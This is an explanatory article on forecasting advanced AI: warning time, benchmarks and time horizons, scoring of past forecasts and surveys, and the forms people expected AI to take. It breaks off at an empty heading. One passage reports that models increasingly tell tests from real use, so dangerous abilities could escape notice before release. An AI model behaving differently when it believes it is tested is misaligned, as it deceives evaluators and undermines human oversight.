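# Predicting the First Advanced AI: What Can Be Known About Its Form, Its Timing and the Warning Before It

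## What is being predicted: form, timing and warning

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and when. Much of it concerns *advanced AI*, meaning AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Governments, AI companies and the researchers who advise them need to know what form advanced AI will take, when it will arrive and how much warning they will have. Its *form* includes how its makers build and train it, whether it is one system or many, and who runs it. The *warning time* is the time between the first sign that decision-makers could recognise and the arrival of the capability.

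The classic argument for wanting advance notice comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagines a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many retellings omit. The sequence may be slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or has to wait for months of experiments. But if it is fast, anyone who hopes to test, regulate or stop it must prepare beforehand, because laws and treaties take longer than redesigns. *International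 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. More notice would reduce the need to take either risk.

### Three questions with separate answers

Good also predicted the machine's form and its date, and did much better on the form. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine "most likely to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks. The match is loose, because he also expected designers to need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and developers have got this far largely without it. He was wrong about the date. The quotation archive organism.earth reproduces the line in which he held it "more probable than not"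 that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

A forecaster can also predict when advanced AI will arrive without predicting its form. For example, extending a rising curve of test scores to the level of a top expert gives a year, but it does not show whether one company or twenty will run the resulting system.

Warning can fail even when everyone can see AI progress. Companies had been releasing steadily better models for years when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current speed-up. The finding startled specialists. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project,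 report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer at under 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, replied that people should have made many of these updates months before, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. If he is right, skilled forecasters lost some of the warning time by waiting for outside confirmation.

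Outsiders also see less than insiders do. A company may have *internal models*, which it has trained or uses but has not released. And Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Whether the warning time is long enough depends on the *response time*, the time needed to decide on a measure and put it into effect after someone recognises a sign. Suppose a sign appears in January, officials recognise it in April, and the capability arrives in December. The warning time is eleven months, but a safety rule that takes ten months from recognition comes into force in February, two months late.

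Some organisations try to save time by agreeing in advance on a *threshold*, a measurable level at which a stated action is supposed to follow. Anthropic has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI doing that research rather than, say, a larger supply of chips.

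### How developers build and test current models

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers rather than on rules written by a programmer. Developers set those numbers in stages. In pre-training, the network processes an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the network better at predicting what comes next. This gives it broad knowledge and fluent language. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the network attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This method suits coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows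 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

To use a model as an agent, a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and runs it in a loop. The model issues a command, receives the result and issues the next command, sometimes for hours. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from work done after pre-training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it answers. Larger pre-training runs were still helping.

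*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Better algorithms achieve more with the same amount, so forecasters also use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as much training compute as before, and its new algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has risen thirtyfold.

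A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A score of 80% on one is hard to translate into anything a planner cares about, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A *capability index* combines many benchmark scores on a single scale so that analysts can compare models over time. METR's estimate for Anthropic rests partly on Anthropic's own index.

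Both kinds of measure leave something out. Bengio and colleagues call abilities "jagged" because a system may excel at a hard task and fail at one that looks simple, and an average hides this. They also note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.

### Gradual, fast and discontinuous progress

The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes speed, which is how quickly abilities grow, from continuity, which is whether they grow along a path that an observer could have anticipated. People often confuse the two by using "fast" and "sudden" interchangeably. The invented figures below show the difference for a measure of ability that has been doubling every year.

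| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Fast but continuous | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Discontinuous | 1 | 2 | 4 | 128 | 256 |

In the gradual series the old rate continues. In the fast series the measure doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Yet each monthly reading in the third year would be only about 26% above the one before, and an attentive observer would already have noticed a change by the end of the second year, when the measure had reached 8 instead of the 4 expected from the old trend.

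The discontinuous series also reaches 128 in year three, but with no such hint. A *discontinuity* is a jump above an earlier trend, measured by how many years of progress at the old rate it equals. Here the earlier trend would have given 8, so the result is sixteen times higher. That is four doublings, and a year's progress at the old rate is one doubling, so the jump equals four years of progress. Progress then continues at the old rate.

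How sudden progress looks also depends on how often people measure it. Someone who tested models once a year would see the fast series go from 8 to 128 and could easily mistake that for a jump.

The same distinction applies to *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Takeoff can be continuous and still be fast. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds the start and end of that period hard to define, and suggests measuring takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. People who expect a fast takeoff think the figure will soon reach hundreds of years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect a figure close to one,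 which would mean there is no takeoff.

### Reading a forecast

Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over possible outcomes rather than a single number. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of a result under around 15 hours and a one in five chance of a result over around 40.

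By early March METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Twelve hours was still below her median, but a model had reached it with ten months of the forecast period left. METR's estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test could not measure the model's horizon precisely. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours instead reflected her uncertainty about models that did not exist yet.

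Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long tail on the late side, because an event cannot arrive earlier than tomorrow but can slip by decades. In December 2026, a hypothetical forecaster gives a 20% chance of advanced AI by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031 and 80% by the end of 2045. The median is 2031, and the average date is well after it. An official who needs two years to prepare should look first at the 20%, which is the chance that the system arrives before the preparations are finished. The tail also affects how forecasts change. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that evidence for later dates can make a forecaster less certain, because it spreads the probability over more years.

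Readers also need to know when a median was published and what conditions it assumes. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. By the following April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a successful pause would not count against it.

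### The choice of event

Much of the apparent disagreement about dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Kokotajlo and colleagues count coding as automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *superhuman AI researcher* must meet a higher bar, which is that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Such a system could still be mediocre at law or medicine. Automating all desk work is a higher bar still, and Lifland and colleagues treat it as roughly equivalent to AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to advanced AI as defined here. They expect the superhuman researcher to arrive, more likely than not, during 2027, but put the probability of the broader system arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

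Visible economic change is another target, and may come much later or hardly at all. Cotra describes people who expect human-level AI within a few years but think it will add perhaps half a percentage point to economic growth. *Takeoff*, by contrast, describes growth of 10 to 30% a year as a possible form of *slow* takeoff. One person could consistently expect automated AI research in 2027, automated desk work in 2029 and 10% growth in 2040, if they think factories, building permits and professional licensing will delay AI's economic effects. A newspaper could accurately report any of these years as that person's date for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the term has no agreed definition.

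Cotra observes that people with the shortest forecasts are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of AGI. For policy, the most important date may be the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, which Mowshowitz includes in his list of forecasting targets. No benchmark records that point, and it could come before any visible economic change, so growth statistics are a poor warning sign.

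### Where AI stands in December 2026

Advanced AI has not arrived, but AI already speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic. The company told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

AI models' R&D-relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November based on tests of public models. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

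Work inside the companies also looks less advanced than the benchmark trends suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths those trends imply, at 80% success, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason to distrust converting time horizons directly into useful work, but it does not contradict METR's finding of faster progress, which concerns the rate of improvement, not the level.

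Forecasters read this evidence differently, but their disagreement has become small. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, while Mowshowitz puts the chance of that below 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

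## Scoring earlier forecasts of AI

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, so a reader told that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 can check how earlier predictions turned out. Many famous dates from the field's first decades passed without human-level AI arriving. Since 2022, however, forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it.

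### What scoring requires

A forecast can be scored only if it answers a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. "An AI system will perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025" is specific enough if someone has said in advance which test conditions count, while "AI will transform mathematics" is too vague. Forecasters say that a question has resolved once its answer is known.

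The forecaster also has to state a probability. AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, a group of experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%. A group of superforecasters, people whom the company Good Judgment picked for unusual accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions, had given it 2.3%. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The experts score (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score proves little, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Over many questions, though, about a fifth of the events to which a forecaster gives 20% should occur.

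The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities for the forecasts, because it would be excellent if the predicted events had seemed unlikely but poor if they had seemed almost certain.

The direction of a forecast's error also matters, but squared error doesn't record it. If a model scores 50% on a test, forecasts of 20% and 80% have the same squared error. A forecaster whose errors are all in one direction can adjust later forecasts to correct for it, but one whose errors fall on both sides can only give wider ranges.

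### The early dates

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That deadline passed in 1985, so his forecast is already off by more than forty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in *Computation* (1967) that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. His forecast is harder to score because "substantially" and "a generation" are imprecise, but on any ordinary reading he was also too early.

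These public predictions came from enthusiasts, and their colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That meant 2022 or later, and so far they have been right. Michie's poll covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. Early forecasters' reputation for over-optimism therefore partly reflects whose predictions were published.

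*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 published predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which the predictor assigned 50% probability. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about something weaker or stronger than human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala then sorted the 95 into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts.

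Both groups most often predicted dates 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%) in that range. Experts also contradicted one another, often by fifty years. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The data did not support a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan could be estimated had picked a date within five years of their expected death.

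Armstrong and Sotala's explanation draws on research into expert judgment. Experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, but someone who predicts in 1970 that AI will arrive in 1990 gets no feedback for twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, which is large but familiar work, from insight, which requires a new idea. People can estimate roughly how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to date the solution of a famous problem, because nobody can predict when the necessary idea will come. Forecasts of the form "AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power" assume that only grind remains, often without any argument for that assumption.

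This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The original paper calls the cluster among experts weak evidence that they prefer those dates. AI Impacts later removed apparent duplicates from the database, along with survey medians that had been counted as single predictions and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. The similarity between experts' and amateurs' predictions doesn't show that the two groups were equally accurate, since in 2012 most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Even a forecaster who always says "about twenty years" will eventually be right. A 2010 prediction that AI was 16 to 25 years away meant 2026 to 2035, a range many forecasters now find reasonable.

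### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys give less weight to outspoken forecasters, because the organisers choose whom to ask. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four rounds of the best-known series, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that for the first round her team contacted 1,634 authors of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. This is a higher bar than advanced AI, because it covers physical work and requires lower cost. The team also asked separately when every occupation would become fully automatable.

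| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% chance that every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected AI to beat people at every task moved 13 years closer. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. The researchers may have had good reason to revise their forecast, but if so, they had missed something in 2022 that was about to become obvious.

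The gap between the last two columns is stranger. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would still need a person. Yet the 2023 survey gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a 69-year difference that apparently came from the wording of the questions. A journalist could accurately quote either date from the survey.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked some people how likely human-level machine intelligence was within 10 years, and others how many years would pass before its probability reached 10%. A consistent person who answers "10%" to the first question must answer "ten years" to the second. But people asked for a probability tend to imply later dates than people asked for a year.

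Each of Grace's respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that analysts must use judgment both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves. If three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 80%, 20% and 5%, the average is 35% and the median is 20%, and analysts could report either as the group's forecast.

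Estimates of very small probabilities depend the most on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the answer in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

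One forecast from Grace's December 2024 survey round, published in 2026, already looks far too late. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers took part, and that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years before that date, though formal validation could take several years.

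### Forecasts that have come due

The 2022 probabilities for the mathematical olympiad come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

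| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group had predicted. General pessimism about technology therefore does not explain their errors on AI.

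Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

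Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people repeatedly. Respondents take the surveys seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks.

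Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, which exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came close to the experts'.

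LEAP's panel forecast when AGI will arrive, defining it, much like advanced AI, as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The familiar 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Including that chance moves the 50% point to the late 2050s, when interpolation puts the conditional probability at 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

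The institute also reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but this result is less solid. The critique that described the extinction question quotes LEAP's wording, which asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 25%.

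Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, and he includes his own forecasts in his scoring. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted that the best model would score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did, but models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 looked on track in October.

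Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd found that they had reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by December, may prove too high.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A reader who knew only the test scores might well have guessed that the effect was large.

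### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Most of these misses came from mixed panels. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a more bullish group of 421 people who answered a survey by the newsletter AI Digest around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
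|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

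The forecasters had some luck, because OpenAI announced its o3 model early enough for many of them to see that the FrontierMath score had already jumped to 24%. Their forecasts were close on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench, and they did not generally underestimate progress on benchmarks. They were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted.

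Forecasts about ordinary tasks gave similar results. In January 2026 Cotra chose five achievements that she thought AI had about an 80% chance each of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance each. If she was right, about five of the ten should happen by then. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August. AI had beaten a Pokémon game at about the level of a ten-year-old and solved every problem at that summer's mathematical olympiad. It could probably also produce a passable simple game from one paragraph of instructions. Whether it had produced a publishable mathematics paper was arguable, and nobody had seen an AI plan a wedding for 100 guests. The post concludes that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, though it notes that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

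*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a bold and detailed forecast scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. SWE-bench scores and company valuations had lagged behind it, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead.

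The scenario's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to July 2029. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At 80%, the takeoff would run from June 2027 to September 2028. These dates assume that the ratio holds, which it may not. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

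The AI Futures Project was also grading its own predictions, and its method affected the result. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power. To keep these from dominating, the project averaged within each category first, which gave 65%. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%. A pace below 100% also doesn't show that the project's forecasts were too early. Its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year when they published, but their median estimates were later.

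### Whether forecasts now run late

Todd concludes that almost everyone expected too little progress in AI. Many of the misses have the same cause, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

These four outcomes from the 2022 tournament all depended on the same improvement in language models, so the chance of all four happening can't be found by simply multiplying their probabilities. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, and we would have to conclude that superforecasters badly misjudged AI. If the outcomes were as closely linked as they could be, the chance would be that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The same calculation for the domain experts gives a range from 1 in 500 to 1 in 12, and a 1-in-12 surprise is not enough to establish bias.

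Todd's account of his own errors supports this reading. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. The new rate held, so this one wrong guess biased all his benchmark forecasts toward slower progress. If progress had fallen back to the old rate, the same habit would have made his forecasts too fast. His other mistake was more systematic. He treated a rise from 10% to 12% as continuing the trend of a rise from 2% to 4%, but steady doubling would take 10% to 20%. Anyone who makes that mistake will forecast too little progress for as long as the trend lasts.

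The results also depend on whose forecasts are scored. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had graded five as right or wrong by September. Four were wrong, all because they expected too much too soon, including Geoffrey Hinton's about the end of radiology and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but Todd also found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. So far, measurable progress has been faster than the panels expected and slower than *AI 2027* predicted.

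It would be a mistake to correct AGI forecasts by the error in benchmark forecasts, because a benchmark score can climb from 2% to 94% while the work it leaves out, such as judging which research is worth doing, improves much more slowly. For example, models came close to Todd's 2030 score on FrontierMath in about a fifth of the time he had allowed. Shrinking the LEAP experts' wait for AGI by the same factor would move their forecast from 2050 to about 2031. The tournament doesn't support such a correction either, since its participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

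LEAP's experts in effect gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (25% of their 80%). Similar experts have predicted several measurable steps toward AGI too late, so a planner has some reason to think 20% is too low, though the scores can't show by how much. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, that result will come too late to help anyone prepare.

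## Judging what kind of system will come first

Unlike Good, who guessed neural circuitry, most people who wrote seriously about advanced AI before 2020 expected some other form. Readers can now compare those expectations with the systems that companies sell, which are large neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text, practise tasks through reinforcement learning and then work as agents with tools. The comparison is provisional because none of these systems is advanced AI yet, and a form that looks unlikely today could still come first.

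### The forms that people expected

For about thirty years the leading candidate was a program whose reasoning programmers wrote out by hand. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from a well-known treatise on logic by searching through the steps that logical rules allow. In 1976 Newell and Simon argued that general intelligence requires only the manipulation of symbols by rules. The approach seemed natural because people can often explain their reasoning step by step, but there was far too much to write down. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, paid people to enter common sense fact by fact, and nobody can state the rules for something like recognising a face. Hand-written programs now have a supporting role, such as the code that often scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

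Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wanted an AI to write most of its own code. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for the term "seed AI", meaning an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, such a program might start with very little intelligence and reach human level or beyond after many rounds of rewriting. The appeal was that the program would do the hard part itself, provided someone found the right starting point.

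AI does now help to improve AI, but by a different route. A model's skills are stored in a vast set of numbers that neither people nor the model can edit line by line. Instead, models write the code and data for training a successor, a separate system that is very expensive to train. Models also had to become strong programmers before they were much use for this, so the process did not start from minimal intelligence.

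Brain emulation does not require an understanding of intelligence. Researchers would preserve a brain, scan it in fine detail, work out from the images how its cells connect and behave, and run the result as software. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI because it had a well-defined target, while AI had no clear measure of how far away success was. They estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail and extended the trend in supercomputer prices to find when a million dollars would buy it. The resulting dates were 2019 for simple models of spiking neurons, 2033 for models of each cell's electrical behaviour, and 2111 for models of individual molecules. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrical models were enough.

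The computing power for brain emulation is more or less available, but the biological data is missing. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain, which used 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The simulation's builders had to guess the wiring from a scan a million times too coarse to show single cells. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half of its roughly 300 neurons for a few minutes. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method had yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and estimated that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

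Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning facilities. They warned that the specialised scanning techniques would be the hardest part to forecast, since few people worked on them and there was no large market for them. Their date still depended mostly on computing power, which had a good trend line.

The economist Robin Hanson relied more heavily on emulation. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulated people, and on his blog Overcoming Bias he argued that emulations would come before human-level AI of the usual kind. He calculated that, at past rates of progress, the usual methods would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, while emulation might take about a century. He dismissed impressive new demonstrations of AI because he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive.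 That rule would have led him to dismiss any demonstration, including the ones that mattered. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, Hanson still thought emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson raised his estimate of the chance that his book would prove a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. The estimate concerns the period after emulations become as cheap as an ordinary worker, so it doesn't show that he had become more confident that emulation would arrive first. The book could prove a useful guide to that period even if some other kind of AI had arrived a century earlier.

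Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers five routes to minds far beyond the human level: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He thought AI might plausibly come first, which looks right so far. However, "AI" covered systems as different as Cyc and GPT-3, so his prediction did little to help anyone prepare for a particular design.

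In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) expected the first advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each focused on a task such as translation or aircraft design, rather than a single system. One service would be developing new ones, so the collection could eventually cover every task without any one agent pursuing broad goals of its own. He thought such agents would be harder to build and would add nothing of value, so he expected high-level services to come first.

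About half of Drexler's forecast has held up. As he described, companies sell AI as a service, train models separately from using them, and automate AI research one task at a time. But he expected specialised systems, and developers found that one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. General agents also turned out to be easy to build from such a model and very popular with customers.

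The closest match came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2016 he described "prosaic" AGI, which would reproduce human behaviour without any new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would take existing learning methods, add much more computing power and data, and probably rely on reinforcement learning. He thought that if this was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years (by 2026 to 2036).

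Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was "more than 10%". He argued that researchers could already study this form of AI, but could not prepare for one that depended on an idea nobody had had yet. Planners can use the same reasoning even when they are unsure of the odds.

### Which features people could foresee

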